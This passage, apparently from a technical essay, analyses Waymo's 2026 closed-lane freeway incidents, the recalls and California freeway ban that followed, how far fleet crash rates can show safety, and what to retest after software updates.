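Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in spring 2026 and, after a software remedy, did so again in autumn. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, a total of six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs on 11 and 19 April and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

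On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority than other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, so an uncertain detection could now affect the car's speed.

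But the incursions continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car briefly used the shoulder while trying to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

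California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited recurring incursions despite earlier corrective actions. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets.

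On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no final remedy on 30 November. The other concerns police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

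#### Perception or planning?

Waymo says its cars did not recognise the signs in the Phoenix events. The cause of the May events is less clear. Waymo attributes them to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If the cars did not recognise the cones, they need better perception, but if they recognised them and drove between them anyway, they need a better planner. The June update changed both, so it does not show whether the fault lay in perception, planning or both.

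The public descriptions of the autumn events don't include why the cars behaved as they did, so it is unclear whether the June remedy was inadequate or a later update weakened it. Waymo also has not published the confidence scores for the signs and cones. It would be premature to call the whole series a robustness failure.

The incidents also came in groups, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so seven entries on one day are weaker evidence about the failure rate than seven separate incidents would be. But if the company detects the first car's mistake quickly, it can protect the others by closing that stretch of road to the whole fleet.

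California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a similar restriction. Local emergency officials can set temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid. These zones work even if a car's perception model cannot recognise the emergency.

### What fleet crash rates can show

By contrast, Waymo says that cars in the same fleet are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers, as Rivers reports.

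Waymo calculated this figure itself by dividing the number of crashes by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, then comparing that rate with an estimate for people driving in similar conditions. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, so outsiders can check part of the data. The human rate is harder to establish because people do not report every minor crash. The result depends on how analysts adjust for unreported crashes and match the roads being compared.

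The overall result can be correct even if the cars are worse than people in a particular situation. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 serious crashes over the same distance, ten of them at lane closures. If the driverless fleet had 20 at closures and 30 elsewhere, its total would be 95% lower, even though it had twice as many at closures as human drivers would have had.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they do not appear in a count of serious crashes. Such a count measures harm that has occurred, but a car that drives at speed past construction workers creates a hazard even if it hits nobody.

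Crash rates are weak evidence about the rarest outcomes, even over long distances. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause about three deaths over 250 million miles. A driverless fleet that covered the same distance without a death could still have a true rate close to the human average.

The nine Tesla crashes do not give a crash rate, because a rate requires the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by visibility. It also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The crashes are evidence of a specific weakness, but they cannot show whether FSD is safer overall than an unassisted driver.

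### What to test again after an update

An over-the-air update can reach thousands of cars within days. The safety case covers the old version, so developers can reuse its evidence only where they can show that the change does not affect it. The amount of retesting depends on what the update changes:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Weights of the perception model | Every condition in the requirements, old errors that may have returned, calibration and thresholds |
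| Confidence threshold | Missed objects, false alarms, fallback rate and diagnostic coverage |
| Camera exposure or image processing | The same as for new weights, because the model receives different images |
| Tracker or planner | Complete drives that include the model's typical errors |
| Driver alerts | Whether drivers notice them and react in time |
| Roads or weather in which the car may operate | Performance in the new conditions and recognition of the new limits |

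The last two rows are easy to neglect because the perception model stays the same. Removing a chime, for example, does not affect any robustness score, but it may invalidate the assumption that a driver will respond to the alert.

Waymo's problem with school buses shows why testing perception alone is not enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while its red lights were still flashing. The first affected software was released on 20 August 2025, and the fault lay in how the system set its priorities. A test of whether the model could detect a school bus might have missed this fault, but a test of the complete stop, including the wait until the lights went off, could have revealed it.

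The remedy needs the same scrutiny as the update that caused the problem. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and filed the recall in December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one on 12 January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

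Developers can limit the danger of an update by sending it to a few cars first, but this mainly catches frequent faults. Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. At that rate, one per cent of the fleet, or 45 cars, would have had about 0.1 incidents in the same period, so almost any trial of that size would have ended without one. To test a fix for closed-lane incidents, developers have to present the updated car with many different closures, in simulation and on a test track, before it returns to the freeway.
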